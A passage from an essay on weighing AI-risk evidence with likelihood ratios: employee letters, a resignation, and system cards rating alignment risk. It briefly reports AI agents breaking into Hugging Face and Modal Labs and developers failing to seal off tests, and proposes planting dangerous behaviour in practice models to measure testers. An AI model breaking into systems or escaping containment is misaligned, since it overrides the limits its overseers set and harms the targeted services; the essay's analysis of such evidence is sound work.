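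The signers also had a recent event in common. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported, Modal Labs. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the Hugging Face attack a "clear and undeniable warning sign". An outsider who has already taken the attack into account shouldn't count it again each time an employee mentions it. A comment based on the employee's own work is more useful. For example, Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team's progress.

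Of the first 1,134 signers, all but 18 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. If an outsider treated each company as one independent opinion that multiplied the odds by 1.5, the letter would raise a 10 per cent belief to 36 per cent. A sceptic would count fewer than four opinions, since researchers move between the companies and talk to each other. A believer would count far more, because over a thousand people signed, and the 267 who did so anonymously could not have been seeking publicity. The list can't settle how many to count, because it doesn't show which names each person had seen before signing.

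Coxon and Hubinger are both on the list, so someone who counted their signatures in July should not have treated Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply in September as two entirely new opinions. The resignation did show that Coxon would give up his job over his view, and Hubinger's reply added a probability and the admission about the missing plan.

### A system card that finds low risk

Anthropic has rated several of its models as posing "very low alignment risk". Such a rating addresses the claim that a particular model could do serious harm by acting against its makers' intentions, which is narrower than the claim in the worked example. Using the invented figures for a reassurance, an outsider who thought this 10 per cent likely before the rating would think it about 7.6 per cent likely afterwards.

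People who trust the company and those who don't would mainly disagree about the 0.7, the chance that the company would publish a reassuring card even if the model were dangerous. Someone who thinks Anthropic's tests would catch most dangerous models might put it at 0.2, which would lower the belief that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. A sceptic might choose 0.9, which would leave that belief at 9.5 per cent. The failures of 2026 support a higher estimate, because several developers wrongly believed that they had sealed off their tests. A developer could estimate this probability better by secretly building dangerous behaviour into some practice models and counting how often its testers reported them as safe.

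Reassurances, like signatures, can be based on earlier ones. Five independent cards with these figures would lower the belief from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. But Anthropic based its judgment of Claude Opus 5 partly on its earlier rating of Fable 5, so the second card should lower the belief by less than a fresh assessment would.

An alarming card would have a much greater effect. If a company publishes a reassuring card with probability 0.7 when the belief is true and 0.95 when it is false, it publishes an alarming one with probability 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. The ratio is 6, the same as for the resignation, and would raise the belief to 40 per cent.

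### Do the numbers only dress up an opinion?

Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about giving odds of extinction without evidence applies to these ratios too. Nobody has counted how often executives give warnings when there is no serious danger, so people can choose a figure that supports their existing opinion of AI and then present that opinion as the result of a calculation.

This is a good reason not to trust the final percentage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who changed several of his published forecasts after the July letter, says they are only guesses. As thezvi reports, he still thinks it is useful to write numbers down, make them consistent and adjust them as evidence arrives. His forecasts were about how the world would handle AI, and the letter made him more hopeful. The letter could therefore reasonably make someone more worried about the technology and more optimistic about the response to it.

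Numbers are also useful for finding where two people disagree. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both start at 10 per cent and treat the warning, the resignation and the reassurance as independent. The believer uses the ratios in the table and reaches about 42 per cent. The sceptic uses 1.06 for the warning, 1.5 for the resignation and 0.95 for the reassurance, and reaches about 14 per cent. If the sceptic adopted the believer's ratio for the resignation alone, the result would rise to 40 per cent, whereas adopting the other two ratios instead would raise it only to about 16 per cent.

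The sceptic and the believer would do better to find out how often researchers become convinced of a danger that isn't there, perhaps by looking at past warnings from scientists in other fields, than to argue about an executive's motives. If the sceptic had started at 1 per cent instead, even the believer's ratios would have raised that only to about 6 per cent. They would then need to discuss why their starting estimates were so far apart, and further resignation letters would do little to explain that difference.
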